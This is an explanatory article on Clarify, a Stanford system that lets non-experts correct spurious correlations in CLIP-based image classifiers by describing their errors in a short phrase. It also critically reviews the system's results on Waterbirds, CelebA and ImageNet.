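# Clarify: Correcting What an Image Classifier Has Wrongly Learned by Describing Its Errors in Words

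## Why classifiers learn the wrong feature, and what it cost to correct them

Clarify lets a person correct an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, by describing its mistakes in words. The person compares pictures the classifier got right with ones it got wrong, and writes a short phrase, such as "water background", for what the wrong ones have in common. Clarify uses the phrase to change how much each training picture counts, then retrains the classifier. Yoonho Lee, Michelle Lam, Helena Vasconcelos, Michael Bernstein and Chelsea Finn developed Clarify at Stanford University.

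The work first appeared in 2023, at workshops of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, under the title *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*. A preprint followed in February 2024, and the full paper, *Clarify*, appeared in October 2024 at UIST, a conference on user interfaces. The workshop abstract proposes using a phrase describing the failure either to reweight the training data or to collect new data aimed at that failure, and reports an average gain of 7.3% on the kind of picture where the classifier does worst. The conference paper keeps only the reweighting and reports a gain of 17.1%.

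### What standard training rewards

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise the average loss over N examples:

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ; θ) the model's prediction, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the prediction departs from the label. Using any image feature that predicts the label lowers the average penalty, even if the feature is unrelated to what the label means. A pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of its meaning is a spurious correlation. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) calls a model's reliance on such a pattern a misconception, because it leads the model to repeat the same kind of error.

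The usual test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training set 95% of each kind have the matching background. The combinations of label and background define four groups, and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists their sizes.

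| Group | Training images | Judging by background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | right |

A rule that ignores the bird therefore gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. Researchers still use the dataset for this purpose, as in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026). Sagawa and colleagues also built a task from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men.

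Researchers check whether a model relies on the shortcut by measuring its accuracy on each group separately and taking the lowest figure, called the worst-group accuracy. In the run that Lee and colleagues report, standard training achieved 96.0% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 63.4% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 95.4% and 31.1%. The average can stay high because the failing group is small. Following Sagawa and colleagues, the average weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a model that gets only 63.4% of them right lowers its average by less than half a point.

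*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many pictures of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can learn to use the drain as its sign of the disease. It then does worse on the patients it is supposed to find, those who have not been treated yet.

### What the labels leave open

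Lee, Yao and Finn formalize this problem by considering the set of functions that a model could represent and that have an expected loss of at most some small number ε on the training distribution. If cows always stand on grass in the training pictures and camels always on sand, this set contains one function that sorts by animal and another that sorts by background, and both classify every training picture correctly. Neither more pictures from the same source nor the usual check on held-out pictures can distinguish them, because both functions get those right too. A single labeled picture of a cow in the desert would distinguish them, but the data contains none, so the information has to come from somewhere else.

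Waterbirds is a milder case, because 240 of its training images contradict the background rule. But a large network can fit those images individually while still relying on the background. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network in the standard way until it stopped improving, it classified every group of training images perfectly but only 60.0% of the worst test group correctly.

A network that classifies birds by their background has usually learned to recognise the birds as well. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one on ordinary Waterbirds images and measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained on images in which every bird matched its background scored 94% on the grey test images, compared with 38.4%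 on the original ones. The error came mostly from the last layer, which turns the features a network has extracted into a decision and which gave the background too much weight. The real feature was difficult to recover in artificial images where a very simple cue matched the label every time and the real feature was much harder to learn. But for ordinary cases, the finding made it plausible that a network could be corrected with little retraining, since it already has the features it needs.

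### Earlier corrections and their price

The direct remedy is to change what training minimises. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, is the method Sagawa and colleagues proposed. It replaces the average loss over all examples with the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Group DRO alone changes little in a large network. Once the network fits all its training images, every group's loss is close to zero, so there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent this complete fit by strongly penalizing large parameters or stopping training early. Standard training then sacrifices performance on small groups to improve the average, which Group DRO avoids. On CelebA, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 41.1% without the extra penalty, the same as standard training's, and 86.7% with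 it.

The method requires a group label, an annotation of the spurious feature, on every training image. CelebA has 162,770 training images, and somebody must know beforehand which feature to annotate. The annotations can be rough, though. Sagawa and colleagues also ran the method without the gender label, replacing it with labels for wearing lipstick and for four attributes unrelated to the problem, and worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%. This is encouraging for a system like Clarify, whose groups come from a phrase and are bound to be inexact.

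Deep feature reweighting (DFR) builds on Kirichenko and colleagues' finding about the last layer. It retrains only that layer of the trained network, on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common, so that the background no longer predicts the label. This takes minutes on a single graphics processor. DFR needs far fewer annotations than Group DRO, but *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) points out that the method still depends on group and class labels for the smaller set. Someone must also suspect that the background is a problem before they can balance the set against it.

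Yoonho Lee's own earlier method, "Diversify and Disambiguate", doesn't require anyone to name the feature in advance. It trains a network with two outputs, called heads, on a shared body. Both heads learn to predict the training labels, while training also pushes their predictions on a pool of new, unlabelled images towards statistical independence. The method uses independence rather than disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer to the other could still be using the same feature. In the cow and camel example, one head should end up sorting by animal and the other by background. The system then picks out the images on which the heads differ most, a person labels them, and the system keeps the more accurate head. Lee, Yao and Finn used 16 such labels by default, though one was enough in one experiment. A person can also choose a head without any new labels, by looking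 at heatmaps of the image regions each head uses.

On a version of Waterbirds without any mismatched training images, this method reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. On CelebA it reached 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a rival method tuned using group labels. It also requires a pool of images in which the spurious correlation breaks down, which may not exist when a model is new.

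Lee and colleagues write in the Clarify paper that earlier approaches need extra annotation on a scale comparable to the original training data. That is true of Group DRO, but not of DFR, and still less of a method that works with 16 labels. The stronger argument for Clarify is that Group DRO and DFR require someone to have already identified the spurious feature, and nobody has a full list of such features for a dataset such as ImageNet, which has a thousand categories.

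### A phrase in place of labels

Lee and colleagues hypothesize that people can give much more useful feedback about concepts than about single images. A group label on one picture provides information about that picture, while the word "forest", attached to the waterbird class, can divide all 1,113 waterbirds in the training set at once. The word is useful only because Clarify relies on CLIP, a model released in 2021 that computes how well a text matches an image. CLIP learned to do this from 400 million pairs of images and texts, so some of the information in the correction comes from that earlier data and not from the person.

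Most systems that collect concepts from people ask which features a model should use. Clarify asks what the model should not rely on, which it calls negative knowledge. Clarify argues that much of what people know about recognising things is tacit. Most people can tell a duck from a crow without being able to write down the rule, yet they can notice that a classifier keeps failing on birds in front of trees. A model that already works well also has only a few failures to name, whereas a full account of the right features could be very long. This is plausible, and the paper cites psychological research on the value of corrective feedback. But its experiments do not include a second group asked to state the right rule, so they do not directly compare the two kinds of feedback.

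*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) had already given some evidence that a sentence can replace many labels. It corrected text classifiers with patches, which are statements of the form "if condition, then consequence". For example, if somebody describes food as "the bomb", then the food is good. For each new text, one part of the system estimates the probability g that the condition holds, and another part predicts the label assuming the consequence is true. The final output is the sum of this new prediction, weighted by g, and the model's original prediction, weighted by 1 − g. A handful of patches raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 points on difficult subsets of restaurant reviews, and matching that by further training took as many as 100 labelled examples.

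A patch states the correct conclusion, so its writer must have worked out the right rule, while a Clarify phrase only describes where the model fails. Patches are applied while the model is in use, after one initial round of training on synthetic examples, and a developer can delete one as easily as a line of code. Clarify changes the classifier itself. The Clarify paper does not cite the patching work and claims to be the first to let non-experts improve a model through language from start to finish.

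### The problem in current models

Waterbirds is artificial, and the classifiers that Clarify corrected in 2024 were simple ones built on top of CLIP. Larger vision-language models, which answer free-form questions about pictures, learn from far more varied data but can still be misled by such shortcuts. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They began with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly and narrowed them down to 124 in which they could trace the error to a specific misleading cue, such as an umbrella that leads a model to answer "rainy" about a sunny scene. The best of 15 models answered 37.9% of these 124 questions correctly, less than the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions the models scored between 64% and 85%.

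The result is below chance partly because the questions were chosen from GPT-4o's errors, which will be hard for GPT-4o and models like it. The generated images are a fairer test. OpenAI's o4-mini, which played no part in the selection, did best on them, with 51.5%, against 82.0% on ordinary questions. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) also notes that more than 60% of the correct answers are option B, so a model's tendency to favor certain answer positions affects its score. All 15 models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and their scores do not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

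Here too, correction reduced accuracy elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues trained one of the models, Llama 3.2 11B, on images with misleading cues, its accuracy on kinds of cue not included in the training rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%.

Newer evidence suggests that better general ability does not reliably remove the problem. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) found that a recent model could be markedly more susceptible to spurious correlations than an older one that it beat on general benchmarks. The broadest study, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026), tested 194 public CLIP-type models without further training. Larger models did better on ImageNet and, less consistently, on CelebA. Size made no significant difference on UrbanCars, a test in which both the background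 and a nearby object are misleading. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. The choice of training data mattered more. Among models trained on roughly two billion image-text pairs, those trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered crawl of the web.

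## From a written phrase to a retrained model

Lee and colleagues explain the system with a toy classifier that should tell squares from ovals but has learned to rely on colour. It recognises blue squares but mistakes red ones for ovals.

### Finding the words

The interface shows images held out from training, one class at a time. For the class "square", it puts the images the classifier got right on the left and those it misclassified as ovals on the right. Every image on the page is a square, so the user doesn't need to check labels and only has to find what distinguishes the two sides. In this example, the squares on the left are blue and those on the right are red.

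The user then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it." Lee and colleagues chose this wording because users may not know what a feature or a model failure is. In the example, the user enters "red".

CLIP turns the phrase into a measurement. It has one network for images and another for texts, and each produces a vector. Training pushed the vectors of matching images and texts together and those of mismatched ones apart. For an image I with vector u and a phrase T with vector v, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

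sim(I, T) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The CLIP model that computes the similarities can differ from the one the classifier is built on. Lee and colleagues always used a large version, ViT-L/14, even when the classifier was built on the smaller ResNet-50 version.

Similarity is a matter of degree, so the system needs a threshold, τ, to decide which images count as red. Users can set it after viewing a sample of images and their similarities, or let the system choose it. The interface then shows the images again, with those above the threshold on the right and the rest on the left. It also shows a score between 0 and 1 for how well the phrase separates errors from correct predictions.

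A phrase can get a low score for two reasons, and the user needs the second display to tell them apart. CLIP may match the phrase to the wrong images. The user will then see blue squares on the "red" side and can try "red square" or "crimson" instead. Or CLIP may find the red squares correctly, but the classifier's errors have little to do with redness. The split then looks right but the score stays low. Rewording won't help, so the user has to go back to the pictures and look for another difference, perhaps in size or orientation.

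All of this assumes that the held-out images contain enough errors to reveal a pattern. Waterbirds makes this condition easy to meet. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that its held-out images, unlike those of the three other benchmarks they used, do not follow the training distribution. Half of the held-out waterbirds are on land, compared with 5% in the training set. Someone with only a random sample of the training distribution would see far fewer mismatched birds and might not notice what they had in common.

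### What the error score measures

To compute the score, Clarify treats a similarity above the threshold as a prediction that the classifier is wrong about that image. It then takes the class-balanced accuracy of these predictions, which is the average of two shares: the share of errors that the phrase flags and the share of correctly classified images that it leaves alone. It tries different thresholds, keeps the best result and rescales it:

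error score = 2 × (best class-balanced accuracy over thresholds − 0.5)

In an invented example, the classifier gets 10 squares wrong and 40 right. At the best threshold, "red" flags 8 of the 10 errors and 8 of the 40 correct images. The share of errors flagged (8/10) and the share of correct images left unflagged (32/40) are both 0.8, so the balanced accuracy is 0.8 and the error score is 0.6. The error score also equals the share of errors flagged minus the share of correct images flagged, 0.8 − 0.2.

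Ordinary accuracy would not work here because it gives "red" the same score as a phrase that flags no images. Both are right for 40 of the 50 images, or 80%. Balanced accuracy gives the phrase that flags nothing 0.5, and therefore an error score of 0.

Lee and colleagues call the score a rough proxy, and with few images it tends to be too high. Because the system picks the threshold after seeing which images are errors, a phrase unrelated to the errors will usually score above zero. With 10 errors and 40 correctly classified images, a phrase that ranked the images at random would average about 0.2. Trying many phrases and keeping the best raises the score that chance alone can produce.

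The score guides the user and determines the threshold unless the user sets it by hand. Clarify retrains with only the highest-scoring phrase for each class. The score does not enter the loss, however, so a phrase that scores 0.6 has the same weight in retraining as one that scores 0.9, although the first will sort many images into the wrong part.

### Retraining on two slices

The finished annotation is a triple of class, phrase and threshold, in this case (square, "red", τ). Up to this point the user has seen only held-out images. Clarify now applies the triple to the training images of the class and divides them into two slices, D> with similarities above τ and D< with the rest. Retraining minimises whichever slice's average loss is larger:

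max( L(D>), L(D<) )

This is the principle of Group DRO, with the two slices in place of annotated groups. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the training set has 950 blue squares with an average loss of 0.2 and 50 red squares with an average loss of 2.0. A change to the classifier would reduce the average loss on red squares to 0.8 but raise it on blue squares to 0.3.

| | Before the change | After the change |
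|---|---|---|
| Loss on 950 blue squares | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Loss on 50 red squares | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Average over all squares (standard training) | 0.29 | 0.325 |
| Larger of the two slice losses (Clarify) | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean of the two slice losses (slice-balanced) | 1.1 | 0.55 |

Standard training gives the red squares little weight and would not make the change, because it worsens the average. The change is an improvement under Clarify's objective, because both losses can be small only if the model relies on something that works for red and blue squares alike, namely shape rather than colour.

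The last row of the table shows a second version that Lee and colleagues tried. It gives the two slices equal total weight throughout training, so in this example each red square counts 19 times as much as each blue one. The maximum instead puts all the weight on whichever slice is doing worse at the moment. The published results do not show the two versions separately.

Clarify retrains only the last layer of the classifier. The CLIP network that extracts the features stays frozen, as in earlier last-layer methods. Lee and colleagues also used no data augmentation (random cropping or flipping of the training images), so each image's vector never changes, and the system can compute it once and store it. Retraining then only requires fitting a linear layer to the stored vectors, which is quick. The researchers write that the objective would suit any form of training, but they tested it only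 with last-layer retraining.

Hill and colleagues' results help explain why such a limited intervention can work. They retrained the last layers of ordinary image and text classifiers on held-out data with varying proportions of each group. Retraining brought no improvement over standard training when the proportions matched the training set, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when they were more even. Hill and colleagues had first suspected a subtler cause in the geometry of the trained features, but their experiments did not support it. The results suggest that Clarify's phrase helps by making the groups more balanced, and that the exact form of the objective may matter less.

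Lee and colleagues leave several details of the retraining unclear. The formula as written includes only squares, so a classifier that called every image a square would minimise it. The ovals must therefore enter the loss somewhere, but Lee and colleagues do not specify how. This matters because the model can easily reduce its loss on red squares by leaning towards "square" on every image, and only the loss on ovals counteracts this. They also do not explain how the objective combines several classes that each have their own phrase. Their published code is for the user interface, so it does not answer these questions.

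Another gap concerns minibatches, the small random samples of training images from which a model learns at each step. Clarify computes the maximum separately within each minibatch. This is workable with two classes, though a batch may contain few or no images from the smaller slice. But ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a random batch of 256 images averages about one image for every four classes, far too few to compare two slices. Lee and colleagues must have drawn larger or specially composed batches, or used the slice-balanced version, which doesn't need this comparison.

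### Additions for ImageNet

ImageNet has a thousand classes, too many for a user to search by hand for patterns, so Lee and colleagues added steps that direct the user to promising ones. They first dropped every class on which the classifier's accuracy was below 0.2 or above 0.8, so that each remaining class had enough correct and incorrect predictions to compare. The captioning model BLIP then described each image in a sentence, and the keyword extractor KeyBERT picked out up to 50 candidate words or phrases per class from the captions. The system computed an error score for every candidate, ranked the classes by their best-scoring candidate, and showed the user the top 100 classes. For each of these classes, the interface displayed the ten best-scoring candidates as a starting point, but the user could write something else.

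The accuracy filter saves time but can miss the kind of failure Clarify is meant to correct. In a class with the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that failed only on a third of the mismatched birds would still be about 98% accurate, so the filter would discard the class. The filter suits classes where the classifier fails on a large share of the images. Ranking by error score is also biased, because with up to 50 candidates per class, some will score well by chance. A person still looks at the images before accepting a phrase, which should catch many of these candidates.

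### Where the mechanism breaks

Clarify depends on CLIP to sort the images by the phrase and, in all of Lee and colleagues' experiments, to provide the features that the classifier uses. The researchers name medical and scientific images as areas that CLIP covers poorly, so both uses could fail together there. A radiologist might describe an error perfectly and find that CLIP cannot pick out the images it applies to, and the frozen features might also lack what the last layer would need to improve.

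Phrases about everyday pictures can also fail, most clearly when they contain a negation. Participants in the user study wrote "no water", "not blond" and "a lot of dark colors and no blue water". Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that CLIP-type models give "a dog" and "no dog" almost the same vector. In one test, models had to choose the correct description of an image from four. CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer named something in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it named something absent, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Models of up to 632 million parameters, twice the size of the ViT-L/14 image network, did no better overall.

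CLIP's text network retains some information about negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the network's internal states that distinguished captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy. They then shifted those states in the direction of negation whenever a search phrase contained a negation. This raised the share of searches whose first result fitted the phrase from 44.9% to 54.3% without retraining CLIP. A current version of Clarify could use this correction, but nearly half of the first results would still be wrong.

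Clarify can work even when CLIP misreads a negation. The phrase "no water" gave one participant their best result on Waterbirds. If CLIP ignores the "no" and the threshold falls in a sensible place, the phrase still separates the birds with water behind them from those without. The retraining objective treats both slices alike, so it doesn't matter which one is labeled "no water". It does matter for the error score, which is computed as if the images above the threshold were the errors. This may be why "no water" is not among the phrases that earned any participant their highest error score.

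Word order and relations cause similar trouble. Sammani and colleagues say CLIP behaves like a bag of words, meaning that its output depends on which words occur but mostly not on how they fit together. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy on three tests of spatial relations was 31%, 47% and 47%. Lee and colleagues' phrase "monitor on a desk", written for ImageNet, can still work because the word "desk" is mostly enough to pick out the right pictures of monitors. A phrase such as "bird in front of a tree" would fail if the classifier handled birds behind trees well, because the descriptions of the two cases share nearly all their words.

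Some words also have more than one meaning. *From What to How* (2025) identified over 220 cases in which CLIP linked an ImageNet class to the wrong images, including "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. Clarify partly avoids this problem because it compares a phrase only with images from a single class, and few images in a class of birds would show the machine.

Clarify is also limited by using only one phrase per class. If the classifier fails on red squares and also on tilted ones, and "red" scores higher, Clarify discards "tilted". The tilted squares are then split between the two slices, where they are again a small part of an average. Correcting the errors on them would take a second round on the retrained classifier.

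Finally, a new last layer can only reweight the features it receives, so the network must already have learned the real cue. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, found that this may not be enough, because a single feature can mix the real cue with the spurious one. They trained a network on images that pair a photograph, which determines the label, with a handwritten digit spuriously correlated with that label. To test how much the network relied on each half, they swapped each in turn for one from another image and measured the change in output. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the effect after standard training, 81.6% after retraining the last layer on balanced data, and 95.6% in a network trained without the spurious correlation.

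Chew and Wang trace most of the mixing to a layer that averages each feature over the whole image, which blends the photograph with the digit. Replacing that layer with one that learns which regions to use, and retraining it together with the last layer, raised the photograph's share to 95.2%. CLIP's image networks do not use plain averaging at this stage, so the loss may be smaller for the classifiers that Clarify corrects, but neither paper measured it.

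## What the user study and the ImageNet study found

Lee and colleagues evaluated Clarify with a user study and a case study. Participants in the user study, who needed no background in machine learning, described classifier errors on Waterbirds and CelebA. In the case study, the researchers used the system themselves on ImageNet.

### What lay users wrote

Lee and colleagues recruited the 26 participants through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They had to be in the United States and have English as their main language, a good record on the site, and some programming experience. After a short tutorial, each participant described errors in the class with the highest error rate in each dataset. This took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, annotators needed 4.4 minutes to label 100 handwritten digits carefully.

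On Waterbirds, participants mostly described the scenery, with phrases such as "forest", "trees" and "water". On CelebA, many wrote "men". Other phrases were less useful. Lee and colleagues found that some were too generic or only named the class, and that some users noticed only very obvious things, such as a large object in the picture. Participants also wrote "birds" and "hair". One person wrote "been generated by ai", which is close to correct because the Waterbirds images are composites. *SpurLens* (2025) raises a related concern that larger vision-language models may get these pictures wrong because they look artificial, not because of the background.

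Participants also noticed that the CelebA classifier kept failing on people with "dirty blonde" or "bleach blond" hair. Lee and colleagues count these as previously unknown spurious correlations, but they look more like borderline cases of the class than an irrelevant cue, because the label "blond" describes hair shade. They may also have been the easiest errors to see. According to the group sizes in *SAGE* (2026), only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in CelebA's validation set are men. If the classifier's worst-group accuracy of 31.1% applies to these men, it missed about 125 of them. Missing one in ten of the blond women would add 287 errors, so most of the mistakes participants saw may have been on images of women.

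### Accuracy after retraining

Lee and colleagues retrained the classifier with each phrase participants wrote. The table shows the results, in percent, for the smaller CLIP network, ResNet-50. Class-balanced training gives both classes equal weight, and CLIP without further training matches each image to the class names.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
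|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained CLIP | 36.6 | 92.2 | 74.0 | 81.9 |
| Standard training | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| Class-balanced training | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Clarify, average non-expert | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| Clarify, best non-expert | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| Clarify, one of its authors | 75.7 | 83.8 | 89.1 | 92.1 |
| DFR (needs group labels) | 78.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
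| Group DRO (needs group labels) | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

The best non-expert beat the author on Waterbirds and nearly matched them on CelebA, so the task doesn't seem to require expertise. On CelebA, even the average participant came within 7 points of the methods that use group labels.

An analysis of variance, which compares the difference between conditions with the variation within them, gave F(1, 24) = 12.96 for Waterbirds (p < 0.002) and F(1, 24) = 262.44 for CelebA (p < 0.001). Follow-up tests found Clarify significantly better than each baseline on both datasets (p < 0.005). A comparison with fixed scores of 63.4% on Waterbirds and 74.0% on CelebA, the best in the table among methods that use neither phrases nor group labels, would give similar F values.

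### How the researchers chose the phrases

The "average non-expert" figure is higher than a real user could expect. Participants wrote roughly three or four phrases per dataset, and Lee and colleagues took the phrase with the best worst-group accuracy from each person, then averaged the results. Computing that accuracy requires group labels, which a user of Clarify would not have. The system itself would select the phrase with the highest error score, but the results tables do not include worst-group accuracy for those phrases. The significance tests have the same problem, because they compare the best of several attempts with a single baseline figure.

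On CelebA, "men" was by far the most common phrase among those with the highest error scores, but only four of the 26 phrases with the best worst-group accuracy mention men. Three more mention women, and the others include "smiles", "glasses", "pink" and "white backgrounds". The participants' best results were still close together, with a mean of 83.6% and a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

Much of the CelebA gain may therefore not have depended on which phrase was used. Blond people make up only 15% of the training set, and class-balanced training raised worst-group accuracy from 31.1% to 65.8% without any phrase. Clarify's objective may have a similar effect by giving more weight to the blond class as a whole. A phrase like "buns" could also have worked through CLIP's associations, since the hairstyle is more common among women. Retraining with randomly chosen phrases would have helped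 separate these explanations, but Lee and colleagues do not report such a control.

The Waterbirds results are better evidence that the words matter. On that dataset, balancing the classes lowered worst-group accuracy, results varied much more between participants (a standard deviation of 9.0 points), and most of the best phrases named vegetation, landscape or water.

### How large the gain was

The text of the Clarify paper reports a gain of 17.1% without naming the baseline, and comparing against any single method in the results table does not give this number. The gain for the average non-expert depends heavily on which method is the baseline, as these differences in percentage points show.

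| Compared with | Waterbirds | CelebA | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6.4 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Class-balanced training | 21.2 | 17.9 | 19.6 |
| Untrained CLIP | 33.2 | 9.7 | 21.5 |
| The best of these on each dataset | 6.4 | 9.7 | 8.1 |

The last row is the most cautious comparison because someone without group labels could have tried all three methods, though they couldn't have known which worked best for the worst group. Its result is also close to the 7.3% that Lee and colleagues reported in their workshop abstract.

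On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose but average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.1%, so on data with the training set's mix of backgrounds, the corrected classifier would make about four times as many mistakes. DFR did better on both measures, with 78.7% on the worst group and 90.8% on average. On CelebA, average accuracy fell by only 2.2 points.

An extended table in the Clarify paper also includes Contrastive Adapter, which adds a small trainable network to CLIP. Lee and colleagues list it as using class labels and additional parameters, but no group labels. With ResNet-50, it reached 83.7% on the worst Waterbirds group and 90.0% on CelebA, slightly more than the best non-expert. The advantage of a phrase is that a person can read it and learn what went wrong.

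The larger ViT-L/14 network left less to correct on Waterbirds, since standard training already reached 79.5% accuracy on the worst group. The author's phrases raised this to 81.8% and lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.7% to 88.8%, although class-balanced training alone reached 63.7%. The researchers report no results from lay users with this network.

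Lee and colleagues also compare Clarify with RoboShot, which uses a language model to alter the prompts CLIP uses to classify images and needs no labelled training pictures. With ViT-L/14, RoboShot scored 45.2% on the worst Waterbirds group, against Clarify's 81.8%. But standard training accounts for 34.3 points of that 36.6-point lead, and the phrase for only 2.3. On CelebA, RoboShot scored 82.6%, and Clarify led by 6.2 points. Lee and colleagues say the comparison is not necessarily fair in either direction.

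### What the two benchmarks can show

Waterbirds and CelebA are reasonable tests of this kind of method, but success on them may not carry over to other data. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared how 22 correction methods ranked on different datasets. The rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

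Bell and colleagues then asked which benchmarks were valid. They required that standard training do clearly worse on some groups, that the benchmark distinguish between methods, and that it rank methods much as similar benchmarks do. To judge similarity, they compared a model trained in the standard way with one trained using weights that counteract the spurious correlation, and measured how much better the second explained the worst group's labels. Waterbirds and CelebA did well on all three.

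They also had two of the highest values on the similarity measure, 1.32 and 2.39, while NICO++ had −0.47. So the spurious correlation is a main source of difficulty in both datasets that Lee and colleagues used. Clarify's results there are weaker evidence of how well it works on tasks where a classifier fails for several reasons at once, as it may on ImageNet.

### Thirty-one hard subpopulations in ImageNet

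In the ImageNet study, which used the ViT-L/14 network, Lee and colleagues wrote phrases for 31 classes. Each phrase divided a class's validation images into a group the classifier handled well and a group it handled badly, called the minority split. After retraining, average accuracy on the minority splits rose from 21.1% to 28.7%, while accuracy on the whole validation set fell by 0.2 points.

The correction probably introduced more errors than it fixed. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the 31 classes contain 1,550. If half of those were in minority splits, a gain of 7.6 points would mean about 59 more images classified correctly. A fall of 0.2 points over all 50,000 validation images means about 100 fewer. Someone who cares about one particular failure might accept that exchange, but the loss is larger relative to the gain than it looks in percentages.

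The test of the gain was also not independent, because the researchers chose the phrases by looking at validation images and then measured the improvement on the same validation set. They do not describe setting any of it aside. They selected slices on which the original classifier did badly, so some of its errors there will have been due to chance. A different classifier would therefore tend to do a little better on those slices even without a real correction.

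Lee and colleagues checked the original classifier on a separate dataset, ImageNet-V2. The classifier was less accurate on the minority split for 25 of the 31 classes, far more than chance would produce, which suggests that most of the weaknesses are real. But they do not report the retrained classifier's accuracy on these images, so the check does not confirm the improvement from retraining.

### Spurious features or difficult labels

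Lee and colleagues' main example is the class "sliding door". The classifier recognised sliding doors inside buildings but failed on every sliding door that was part of a car. The researchers explain that cars rarely appear with this label in the training set, so the classifier learned to treat a car as evidence against the label.

Another possible explanation is that some images have more than one correct label. ImageNet also has a class called "minivan", so a photograph of a minivan with a sliding door belongs to both classes. If a classifier answers "minivan", the benchmark counts the answer as wrong even though it is correct. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set and found that 33.3% of the images show objects from several ImageNet classes. They write that the original label typically depends on the search query that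 retrieved the image, and often does not match the most prominent object.

The same doubt applies to the phrase "computer mouse" for the class "space bar" and to "desk and laptop" for "mouse". Volkov and colleagues cite a picture originally labelled "computer mouse" that also shows a space bar, a keyboard and a desk. If retraining makes a classifier choose "space bar" for such a picture, the classifier has learned which of several correct labels the dataset tends to use.

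About a dozen of the 31 phrases describe a variety or property of the object itself, such as "tea cup" for "cup", "black minivan" for "minivan" and "pink velvet" for "velvet". A tea cup is a kind of cup, so failing on tea cups shows that the classifier has learned the class incompletely, but not necessarily that it relies on something irrelevant. "Pond" for "terrapin", "tall grass" for "partridge" and "museum display" for "breastplate" are closer to the background problem in Waterbirds.

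Volkov and colleagues put the share of wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set at about 12%, while earlier work summarised in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) estimated about 20%. Wrong labels are more common among the images that a classifier gets wrong, which matters for a system that asks people to look at errors. Guo measured this in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), using Volkov and colleagues' labels. Of the images that one ordinary classifier got wrong, 28% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label.

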